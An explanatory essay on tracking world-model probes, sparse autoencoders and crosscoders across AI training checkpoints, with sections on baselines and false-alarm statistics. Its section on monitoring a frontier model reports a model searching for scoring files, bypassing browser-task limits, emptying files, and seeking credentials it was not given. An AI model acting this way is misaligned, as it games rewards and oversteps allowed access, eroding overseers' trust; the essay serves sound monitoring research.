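# Practical obstacles to tracking world-model probes during frontier AI training

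## What a world-model probe is and how it would be used during training

A world-model probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact about the world, such as the colour of a disc on a game board, from a neural network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes while processing an input. A world model here is a set of internal representations that track the state of whatever the data describe and how that state changes. Most published work applies these probes to networks that have finished training. The proposal is to run them repeatedly while a large AI system is still training, in the hope that a rising probe score will reveal a developing capability earlier than behavioural tests would.

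Training changes a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns inputs into activations and outputs. Engineers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and anyone who has a checkpoint can run the network as it was when the copy was saved. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, goes through several stages of training. Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, list the usual ones: pretraining on generic data, fine-tuning on data for particular tasks, and post-training with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it produces whole attempts at a task, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers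 can apply a probe to checkpoints from any of these stages.

### Reading one square of an Othello board

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built for *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses in a line. One move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands, so recovering the board from a list of moves takes some computation. The network's input consisted only of these lists, written with 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and included neither the rules nor the layout of the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error rate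 on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

Take a single square, E6. After twenty moves the network holds, at any given layer, a list of 512 activations; call it x. A linear probe for E6 is a table of numbers W with 512 columns and three rows, one row for each possible answer: black, white or empty. Its prediction is

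p = softmax(Wx)

Multiplying each row by x, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives one score per answer. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which turns the scores into probabilities. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for black, white and empty become 67%, 24% and 9%, so the probe's answer is black.

To fit W, a researcher needs many positions and the correct state of E6 in each. These correct states are the ground truth, and in Othello a short program can compute them by replaying the moves. An optimiser then adjusts W, but not the network's own weights, until the probabilities match the ground truth as closely as possible. The researcher scores the probe on positions that were not used to fit it. Covering the whole board takes 64 such probes, one for each square.

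The linear probes that Li and colleagues first tested never got below 20% error on the trained network, not much better than the error of about 27% on an untrained copy. Adding one nonlinear layer to the probe cut the error to as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with roughly 26% on the untrained copy. This suggested that the activations encode the board nonlinearly.

That reading was wrong because the probe used the wrong labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe on the same network then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. The paper warns of the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".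 During a training run, a flat accuracy curve may mean that the capability is absent or that someone labelled the squares in the wrong terms.

A probe can be accurate even if the network doesn't use the information the probe decodes. A causal test checks whether the network uses it by changing the activations and seeing if the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues edited activations until their probe gave a different state for one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions reachable in legal play, the edit cut the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit, adding the probe's own direction to the activations at each layer (2.72 errors down to 0.10). They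 also found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the correct board does, so the network probably has some shortcut that bypasses the full board.

The Othello result extends beyond that one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding of the board.

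### What counts as a world model

People use "world model" so loosely that two researchers can disagree without noticing that they mean different things. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) offers a definition that an experiment can test. It distinguishes the world W, which produces the observations, from the data X, which an observation function α derives from W. In Othello, W is the board with its discs and X is the list of moves. The network maps X to outputs Y through intermediate activations Z, and f₁ is the part of the computation that maps X to Z.

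The activations contain a world model M if two functions exist. One, φ, maps the world to a simplified description of it, for example the colours of the 64 squares. The other, g, maps the activations to the same description, and g is the probe. The two must agree:

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

Running the network part of the way on the observed moves and then applying the probe gives the same answer as describing the board directly. This holds only approximately in real networks.

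Without a limit on g, the definition would be trivial to satisfy. A powerful enough probe could take activations that only preserve the list of moves and compute the board itself, so its success would not show that the model represents the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore require g to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance, typically linear ones. They also want φ to be simple, or at least something a person can state. The limit on g is why the step from nonlinear to linear probes mattered for Othello-GPT.

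Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function reads M straight from the data. Plain counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of things like countries and their capitals, so a probe that finds geography inside a language model may be finding what was already in the text. The model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function reads M from the outputs, which excludes tasks that require outputting the variable directly. "Emergent" here does not refer to sudden appearance during training. The model is "causal" if M predicts some aspect of the output, which is what the Othello edits tested.

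The definition has two limits that matter for frontier systems. It covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions to future work, so a probe that satisfies it shows that a network tracks a situation, not that it can simulate what would happen next. The paper also speculates that the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which holds only for some kinds of input. A high score on chess transcripts would then be little evidence that the same network has a world model when it reads a contract.

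### What a score has to beat

Whether an accuracy of 75% is good depends on the control baseline, which is the lower accuracy a probe can reach without any learned information. There are several ways to compute this baseline.

The baseline that is easiest to compute uses only class frequencies. In Li and colleagues' data, a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. Nanda and colleagues guessed the most common colour for each square at each point in the game and were right 61.8% of the time.

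The next check is to probe an untrained network. Random weights scramble the input without destroying it, so a probe can still pick up some information about the moves. Linear probes on untrained networks reach 71 to 73% accuracy in one of the two Othello papers and 34 to 37% in the other. Differences in labels or fitting could explain the gap. Whatever the cause, each study needs to measure its own baseline, using the same labels and fitting procedure as for the trained network.

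Neither check measures how much the probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes measuring this with a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps wherever it occurs, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The paper tested this on ELMo, an early language model, using probes for parts of speech, which are grammatical categories and not world state. A linear probe and a nonlinear probe were almost equally accurate on the real tags, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the nonlinear probe 92.8%, giving selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 points.

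In the same paper, ELMo's first layer scored higher than its second on accuracy (97.2% versus 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective by 5.4 points. The ranking of two checkpoints could likewise depend on whether accuracy or selectivity is plotted.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controlled baselines but object that control tasks, which give each word a fixed random tag, are artificial and that the best possible model for them only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probe reads a random network instead of a trained one. The control score therefore depends on both the network and the probe, and it would change from checkpoint to checkpoint during a training run.

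Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the way to tell a real signal from the probe's own ability to learn the task. Newer control tasks fit the specific problem more closely. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, to separate successful from failed cases rather than to read world state. Position in the reasoning alone predicts success to some degree, so one of its controls shuffles the true labels among cases at the same position. The real probes scored higher than this control by an average of 0.26 and 0.28 in AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). An Othello version would shuffle the labels for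 E6 among games at the same move number. The control probe could still use how full the board is by then, so subtracting its score from the real probe's would leave what the real probe reads about the particular game.

### The indicator, step by step

Using a probe to inform decisions during a training run takes seven steps. Suppose the capability of interest is finding bugs in programs.

1. Choose a target variable, the quantity the probe will predict. It should be something the capability plausibly needs, for instance the value that a program's counter holds after a given line.
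2. Label examples. For code one can run the programs and record the counter, which gives ground truth almost for free. Few subjects are so convenient.
3. Run a checkpoint on the examples and store its activations at chosen layers and positions.
4. Fit a probe or apply an old one. A refitted probe, trained afresh on each checkpoint, finds the information wherever it now sits. A frozen probe, fitted once and left unchanged, tests whether the information still lies in the same direction, so its score can fall because the information vanished or because it moved.
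5. Compute the baselines for the same examples and subtract them. Because control accuracy depends on the network, this means new control probes at every checkpoint.
6. Plot the result against training steps, next to a behavioural score for the same skill. The number of steps between a change in the first curve and the matching change in the second is the lead time. The idea depends on that gap being positive and reasonably stable, and evidence on this so far comes mostly from small models.
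7. Decide whether to act. A developer might respond to a rising curve with a causal test, with more expensive behavioural tests, or with tighter safeguards before training continues.

The measurement becomes a capability indicator only at the last step, when people use it to judge what a model can do or will soon be able to do. The team should choose the threshold before the run, because once they have seen the curve they can find a reason to discount any rise. Steps 3 to 5 are repeated for every checkpoint, layer and variable, so the work accumulates there.

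### Why look inside, and the reply from behavioural tests

Developers already track capabilities by giving the model tasks and scoring its answers. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) calls large suites of automatically graded tasks the predominant approach, and argues that they miss evidence that longer, messier real-world tasks provide. Both kinds of task test behaviour, so although success shows that a model can do something, failure may only mean that the tester did not draw out, or "elicit", the ability with the right prompt, tools or extra training.

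*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this asymmetry to argue that anyone who says a model lacks a robust world model must either examine its internals or explain why their behavioural test elicits everything the model can do. The paper focuses on forecasting. It argues that agents with robust world models cope better with unfamiliar data, so knowing whether a model has one helps predict what later agents will be able to do. I think the paper's argument about behavioural tests is strongest for pretraining checkpoints, which have not been trained to follow instructions and may fail a test for that reason alone.

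*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further, arguing that interpretability should count as a form of evaluation in its own right, able to predict problems, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A probe curve could meet that condition if its threshold were fixed in advance, but not if somebody interpreted the curve only afterwards.

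Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) present the opposing case in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters on turn-by-turn directions for trips through Manhattan, and fitted a linear probe to read the current intersection. They then tested behaviour more strictly than by checking the next turn. Two routes that lead to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, have exactly the same legal continuations, and the paper's compression score measures how often the network treats two such routes alike. They also forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones, and counted how many trips still reached their destination by a valid route.

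| Training data | Probe accuracy | Compression score | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probes score well above the 0.10 that an untrained network gets. But two of the three networks perform far worse when about one turn in ten changes.

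The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games has a compression score of 0.98, and the version trained on championship games scores 0.00. Vafa and colleagues say that the older diagnostics show both performing similarly. That slightly understates the difference probes found, since the lowest error of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes was 1.7% on the random-game network and 9.4% on the championship network. Even so, a 9.4% error would not lead anyone to expect a compression score of zero.

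The elicitation argument does little to defend the probes in the case of the taxi networks. The test reads the probabilities of the next turns directly, so there is no prompt to get wrong, and detours make the networks fail at the task they were trained on. The argument is stronger against the results from the same paper's logic puzzles, where the team had to prompt large language models in words. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression.

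A better explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A probe shows that information is present at some layer, but later layers may use it badly or not at all. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) found something close to this in 24 chess networks of 86 million parameters. Networks trained on the largest datasets made legal moves in at least 99.75% of test positions. But an opponent that chose its own legal moves to provoke an illegal reply succeeded in at least 97% of games against every network trained on ten million random games. A second opponent, which steered towards positions where the board probe was most wrong, provoked fewer illegal moves than a random opponent did against all twelve networks trained on random games. When networks trained on the largest datasets did make an illegal move against this second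 opponent, the board read by the probe was usually accurate enough to show that the move was illegal.

This does not overturn the Othello result, because the chess probes read only the last layer, whereas the Othello interventions began earlier in the network, where later layers could still respond to them. Training may also affect how much a network relies on its internal representation of the board. Gupta and colleagues found that edits to small Rubik's cube networks succeeded more often when training had included explicit prediction of the cube's state. A developer who wants to treat a rising probe score as a sign of capability would therefore have to repeat the causal test during training, because the result from one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

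## Choosing what to probe before the capability exists

A supervised probe, which a researcher fits to labelled examples, can find only variables that somebody has thought to name. In Othello, the variables are easy to list from the board, and even there the first choice of labels was wrong. A developer waiting for an unfamiliar capability in a frontier model has no such list to start from.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model has the same limit, because it requires a description of the world that is simple or that a person can at least state. In one of their examples, a network predicts the next character of Amazon reviews, and the description is a human labeller's judgement of the reviewer's mood. If nobody can describe a variable, researchers can't produce the labels needed to fit a probe.

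How much this matters depends on what the developer knows beforehand. In the easiest case, the developer knows which variable to probe but not when the model will begin to represent it. An example is the value of a program's counter after a given line. Tracking it takes one probe, repeated at each checkpoint.

Choosing what to probe is harder when the developer knows the task but not which variables the model will use to do it. A company may expect its next model to find more security flaws in software, and it can write tests for that skill. But a person can find a flaw by working out which data an attacker controls or by remembering what similar flaws looked like, and a network might use another method entirely. Othello-GPT, for example, probably takes a shortcut that doesn't require working out the full board.

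The hardest case is a capability that nobody has imagined, because there is no test for it and no variable to probe. Only methods that start from the activations can help, and the evidence for them is the weakest.

### Starting from human concepts

The obvious variables to probe are those that human experts already use. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough test of this approach across a training run. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself, combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. The study probed the network without the search, at every layer and at many checkpoints. Based on its published dimensions, the main body of the network has a little over 20 million weights, far fewer than a frontier language model.

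A concept in this study is any function that turns a chess position into a number. Many came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose evaluation function gives a position separate scores for features such as king safety, mobility and passed pawns. The team wrote another 116, mostly simpler ones, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. Since every concept is a small program, labeling the positions took almost no work. The positions came from 100,000 human games, so changes in AlphaZero's own style of play could not affect the test set.

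For each concept, layer and checkpoint, the team refitted a linear probe. For concepts that take a range of values, fitting meant choosing weights w and a constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (w·z + b − c)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations at one layer, c is the true value of the concept, N is the number of positions, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the probe's weights. The last term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a few activations. The score, r², is the share of the variation in the concept that the probe explains. It ranges from 0 for always guessing the average to 1 for perfect prediction. As controls, the team also fitted probes to the network's raw input and to random numbers. The first control shows what the network's computation has added, and the second shows how well a probe with this many weights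 can fit data with no real pattern.

Probe accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around training step 32,000 of 1,000,000. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low at first, began climbing substantially after step 16,000, passed 0.75 in the deeper layers by step 64,000 and levelled off at about step 128,000. A second training run gave much the same curves. So when the variables are available in advance, repeated probing shows when they appear. However, AlphaZero's choice of opening moves also changed rapidly in the same period, so someone watching only its play would have noticed a change too.

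A few concepts scored near zero for the whole run, and others scored only slightly higher. These were disproportionately about pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect that their probe is the cause. A board has more pawns than any other kind of piece, so the information may be spread over more activations than the probe's sparsity penalty allows. In their hypothetical example, the network raises one activation at the queen's square when the queen can be captured. A sparse probe would pick up only the squares where this happens most often, so it would score below 1 even though the network holds all the information.

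Concepts that include a judgement cause a different problem. Stockfish's "threats" score was relatively hard to predict, while probes scored high on narrower concepts, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen or has a mating threat. The network may well detect the threats but weigh them differently from Stockfish. A low probe score on a composite rating therefore has too many possible explanations, which is a reason for developers to probe narrow facts first.

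The probe's errors also revealed a new variable to track. The team examined the 0.05% of positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation was most wrong. In 12 of these, the probe's estimate favoured White more than Stockfish's did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a half-finished queen exchange because its search will play the exchange out, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take some account of it. "Halfway through a queen exchange" was not on the original list of variables, and the team found it by asking what the failures had in common. Adding variables this way takes little effort, but it works only near concepts already on the list.

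### Concepts that humans lack

AlphaZero also plays better than any human, which suggests that it tracks things no human list contains. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for them in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They first took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and counted how many independent directions each set spanned in the network's inputs and activations. In the raw inputs, the counts were almost equal, at 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games. At layer 19, near the end of the network, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. This difference is only weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts humans lack, because a direction is not the same thing as a concept.

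To find individual concepts without labels, the team used AlphaZero's search. In any position the search settles on one line of play and rejects others. If some concept explains the choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line, so the team looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfies

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every depth t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen line and into a rejected one. For plans whose point is to avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. The team used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas that the network learned late.

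To test whether a vector carried usable knowledge, the team took the latest checkpoint that agreed with the final network on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and tested it on new ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. A second filter removed 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

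Four grandmasters then solved puzzles built from the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Their scores rose by 42, 25, 16 and 6 percentage points. The test was small (the 6-point gain is one extra puzzle out of 16), but the players also said that some ideas were new or "not natural". Together, the scores and comments make it plausible that a list drawn up by chess experts would have missed real and useful variables.

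The method comes too late to choose probes for the current training run, because it needs a strong network that has nearly finished training and a search good enough to determine which line is better. It would be more useful in the next run. The vector v assigns a score to any position, so a developer could use those scores as labels for a probe on the successor network without having to name the concept. Nobody in these studies tried this, and such a probe could only cover concepts the older network had already learned.

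### Features that get their names afterwards

Language models have no search tree to supply contrasts, so researchers have mostly turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates the activations for any given input. Each direction, with its strength, is a feature. A person, or now another language model, reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a name. Because features are named after they are learned, researchers don't have to guess the variables in advance.

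Tracking features through training is awkward, because two autoencoders trained on two checkpoints produce two unrelated dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once:

f(x) = σ( Σ_θ W_enc^θ a^θ(x) + b_enc )

â^θ(x) = W_dec^θ f(x) + b_dec^θ

Here a^θ(x) is the list of activations that checkpoint θ produces on input x. The first equation combines the activations from all checkpoints into one shared list of feature strengths, f(x), with σ setting most of them to zero. The second rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list, using that checkpoint's own set of directions, W_dec^θ. Training penalises long directions, so a feature missing from a checkpoint has a direction of almost zero length there. Plotting the length against training steps shows the feature forming.

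Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* for Pythia, a family of open language models with many public checkpoints. They used 32 checkpoints each of the 160-million and 6.9-billion-parameter versions. To test the length measure, they also refitted linear probes at each checkpoint of the small model to predict when a feature was active. The probes' error and the feature's length had an average correlation of −0.87, so for most features a crosscoder and a series of refitted probes would produce similar curves.

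Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began forming around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which activate when a text starts to repeat an earlier sequence and help predict how it continues, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from the small model. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity is a poor guide to when a particular feature will appear.

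In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used fewer checkpoints and studied which features matter for making a verb agree with its subject in the one-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without it, then calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect. In Pythia, the features that mattered after one billion tokens included one for the letters "ans" in words such as "vans". A feature for plural nouns describing people mattered after four billion tokens, and one for prepositions mattered after 286 billion. The preposition feature had 99% of its effect at that last checkpoint.

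Accuracy on the task barely moved between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. This is good evidence that internal measurements detect changes that behavioural tests miss. But a developer who treated each new feature as a sign of a new capability would have raised repeated false alarms.

Both studies also worked with hindsight. Bayazit and colleagues picked checkpoints where accuracy or activations had visibly jumped, and included the final one. In the crosscoder of Ge and colleagues, the sum in the first equation runs over all 32 checkpoints, so the shared feature strengths depend partly on activations from step 143,000, which do not exist when a run has reached step 1,000. A developer could retrain the crosscoder as each checkpoint arrives, using more compute as the number of checkpoints grows. But a feature that is easy to trace back from the finished model may look like noise when it first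 appears. Feature names are also least reliable at that stage, since Bayazit and colleagues found features from very early checkpoints generally harder to interpret.

There is also no single correct dictionary of features to recover. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies a crosscoder to weights instead of activations, following the weights for each word in a model's vocabulary across checkpoints. It notes that its method of splitting these weights into features does not have a unique solution. Two teams could therefore fit the same checkpoints equally well and get different dictionaries.

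Some evidence suggests that the features with the clearest names are not the ones a model depends on most. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia at 160 and 410 million parameters, and linked features across checkpoints when their activity on 20,000 tokens was sufficiently similar. In the smaller model, 51 features stayed stable through most of training, and removing them all raised the model's prediction loss by 0.90, from about 2.9. Removing only the 32 that a language model had named with reasonable confidence raised the loss by 0.001, while removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91.

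Many of those 19 responded to broken characters and fragments of text, which don't seem to reflect a capability, and the 0.91 is highly uncertain (95% interval 0.06 to 2.55). A feature that matters only for a rare skill would also barely change average loss on ordinary text. Still, a reviewer who discards every feature without a clear name will probably discard some that the model relies on.

For the case in which neither task nor variable is known, there are indicators that skip individual features altogether. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) fits a set of prototypes, each standing for a cluster, to a network's activations. The prototypes start to separate when a precision setting β exceeds

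β_c = 1/λ_max(Cov(z))

where λ_max(Cov(z)) is the variance of the activations z along the direction in which they vary most. As the activations spread out during training, that variance grows and the threshold falls. The paper found that, while an autoencoder was training, the state of its features after 5% of training partly predicted how cleanly they would end up matching parts of speech. The top tenth reached a purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth 0.47, against 0.22 by chance. The same quantity also gave early notice of training failures, but only in experiments with one random seed each.

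Such an alarm would show a developer that structure is forming or collapsing, but not what that structure represents. RankMe, which measures how many directions the activations effectively use, also works without labels or a named variable, but it still requires examples of the task.

### Using smaller models and dividing tasks into parts

Developers usually train small models before large ones, so they could look for variables in a small model and then follow them in the large one. The overall pattern seems to carry over. Ge and colleagues saw the same fading and emerging groups of features in two Pythia models, one more than 40 times as large as the other. Stecher and colleagues found nearly the same number of stable features in their two models, 51 and 49.

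However, a similar pattern is not enough for a probe, because the particular variable must also exist in the larger model and play the same role there. Some features' roles changed even between models of 160 and 410 million parameters. Removing a matched set of narrow features did not measurably raise the loss in the smaller model. In the larger one, it raised the loss by 0.24, compared with 0.14 for removing a set of broad but short-lived features. And if only the large model will have the capability of interest, the small model may not contain the variable at all.

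A network can also stop using a variable as it improves. In AlphaZero, the probe for Stockfish's measure of material imbalance, which compares the two sides' pieces, became less accurate in later layers after about 100,000 training steps. A developer who had taken that variable from a weaker network would have seen probe accuracy fall while the network was getting stronger.

When the task is known, another option is to divide it into parts and probe each one. Grammar is the best example. Pythia's one-billion-parameter model went from near chance to above 90% on subject–verb agreement between 128 million and four billion tokens of training. Bayazit and colleagues saw signs that, within that range, it learned agreement with irregular plurals before agreement across a distracting clause. Ge and colleagues found a matching order inside the 160-million-parameter model. For sentences like "The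 teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the phrase in between and the point where it ends. On this task and two others, changing a few tens of features was enough to break or restore the model's performance, which shows that the model relied on them.

Someone tracking those parts could have followed a sensible sequence, from plural nouns to intervening phrases to the ends of phrases. But linguists have been dividing up grammar for centuries, and the researchers picked out the relevant features from a fully trained model. Three different features were also the most important at different points in training, so the curve for any one of them could fall while the overall skill improved.

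For security flaws, a comparable list might include which values in a program come from a user, how much memory a buffer has, and whether the program has already checked an input. As with the counter, running the program gives the correct values in simple cases. The section "Finding correct labels outside games and simulations" covers harder ones. Any such list is a guess about how the network will acquire the skill. If the network learns to recognise flaws by their resemblance to known ones, all three curves could stay flat while the capability grows.

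### Monitoring a frontier model during post-training

The closest documented practice in a frontier run comes from Anthropic. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes monitoring internal activations during post-training, which the company had not done at such a scale before.

The team trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a post-training snapshot, about two thirds of the way through the network. It started with a list of concepts chosen in advance, including reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept and used them to find matching features. The team later added other features it noticed while reading individual transcripts.

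The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript. It flagged a transcript if that value was higher than in about 99% of the transcripts in a calibration set. A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and the team dropped clusters in which the feature was active for innocuous reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying clusters.

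Anthropic gives three examples. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, which it eventually found. In another, the model got around the limits of a web browser task by running commands through the application finder, and features for stealthy investigation and security bypass were active. In the third, a fault in the training set-up left the model without a tool for deleting files it had to delete, so it emptied them instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered doing so. The examples show that this kind of monitoring can find episodes worth knowing about, but not how many similar episodes it missed.

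The listed concepts concern the model's conduct, so this was not a search for new capabilities. None of them resembles a square on a board or a counter in a program. Awareness of being tested comes closest, because whether a conversation is a test is a fact about the model's situation. The autoencoder also came from a single snapshot of the model, so its dictionary has no entries for features that form later.

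Even a well-chosen feature may not do what its name suggests. In a separate investigation, the team studied an episode in which the model had searched for credentials it had not been given. They amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, which strongly suppressed the searching, often because the model stopped and refused. The feature was named after the passages on which it is active. That is enough for flagging a transcript, but it does not establish whether the feature increases or reduces the behaviour.

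### How a long list produces false alarms

Probing for many variables because nobody knows which will matter produces many false alarms. Under the 99th-percentile rule, about 1 in 100 ordinary transcripts will exceed the threshold for any one feature. With 100 features that vary independently, 63% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so the clustering and the manual review are essential.

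The same arithmetic applies to probes on checkpoints. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 probes on 50 checkpoints, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. That makes 50,000 tests and, if nothing at all has changed, an average of

1,000 × 50 × 0.01 = 500

false alarms. They will not be spread evenly. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, and a developer will normally reuse the same test examples, so a probe that is unlucky once is likely to be unlucky several times running. On a graph that looks like a steady trend.

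Rare targets make the problem worse. Stecher and colleagues tried to use activity at step 1,000 to predict which features of their smaller model would end up among the stable 51. Their predictor had an AUROC of 0.80, but only 1.2% of the candidates were genuine, and 33 of the 37 it ranked highest were wrong. Picking 37 at random would have found fewer than one genuine feature on average, compared with the predictor's four, so the signal was real but too weak to justify interrupting an expensive training run.

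Standard corrections for this include the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5% across 50,000 tests, each test must use a threshold of one in a million. A probe's score would then have to rise by about 4.8 standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in a score) to raise an alarm, instead of 2.3.

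The stricter threshold misses more real changes. If a real change raises a score by three standard errors, and the chance errors follow a normal distribution, the 1% threshold catches it 75% of the time and the one-in-a-million threshold 4% of the time. Getting back to 75% with the stricter threshold would take about 3.3 times as many test examples for every probe. Cutting the list to 20 probes would allow a looser threshold, but it would raise the detection rate only to 19% and again risk leaving out the variable that matters.

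The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected proportion of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the tests by p-value, smallest first, and finds the last position k where the p-value is at most k/50,000 times the proportion of false alarms the developer will tolerate. It then counts the first k results as alarms. The table compares the rules on an invented run in which 500 of the 50,000 tests involve a real change of three standard errors.

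| Rule | Threshold per test | Real changes caught, out of 500 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1% | 375 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, tolerating 10% false | about 0.04% | about 180 | about 20 |
| Bonferroni, 5% risk overall | 0.0001% | 20 | almost always none |

The best rule depends on what an alarm triggers. If it pauses the run, people would soon learn to ignore a system that raised 495 false alarms. If it only triggers another measurement, the loose threshold is better, because the second measurement can filter out most of the false alarms. Repeating each of the 870 flagged tests on fresh examples, again at the 1% threshold, would leave about 281 of the real changes and 5 of the false alarms. However, fresh examples only correct for chance errors in the first sample. If the labels are wrong in some consistent way, a false alarm can pass the second test as easily as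 the first.

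## Finding correct labels outside games and simulations

A probe score measures how well the probe's answers match a set of labels, so it is only as trustworthy as those labels. In Othello, the labels are exact. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) lists similar probing studies of chess, checkers and mazes. All of these are closed worlds, in which fixed rules determine the state and a program can compute the label for any input.

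Exact labels save work and also make probe results easier to interpret. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, probed language models on a synthetic task about moving through a grid. They argue that they can draw strong conclusions from a probe because they have an exact model of how the grid world produces its text. If the probe scores low, for example, bad labels cannot be the reason.

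A program can even compute correct labels for uncertainty. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), ordinary language models read long sequences from hidden Markov processes, which are random processes whose visible symbols depend on a state the model never sees. The researchers knew each process, so they could compute the probability of every hidden state after each symbol and fit linear probes to those probabilities. For one process, the probabilities of the hidden states and those of the next symbol are linear functions of each other, so even with perfect labels, no linear probe can distinguish a network that tracks the hidden state from one that only predicts the next symbol.

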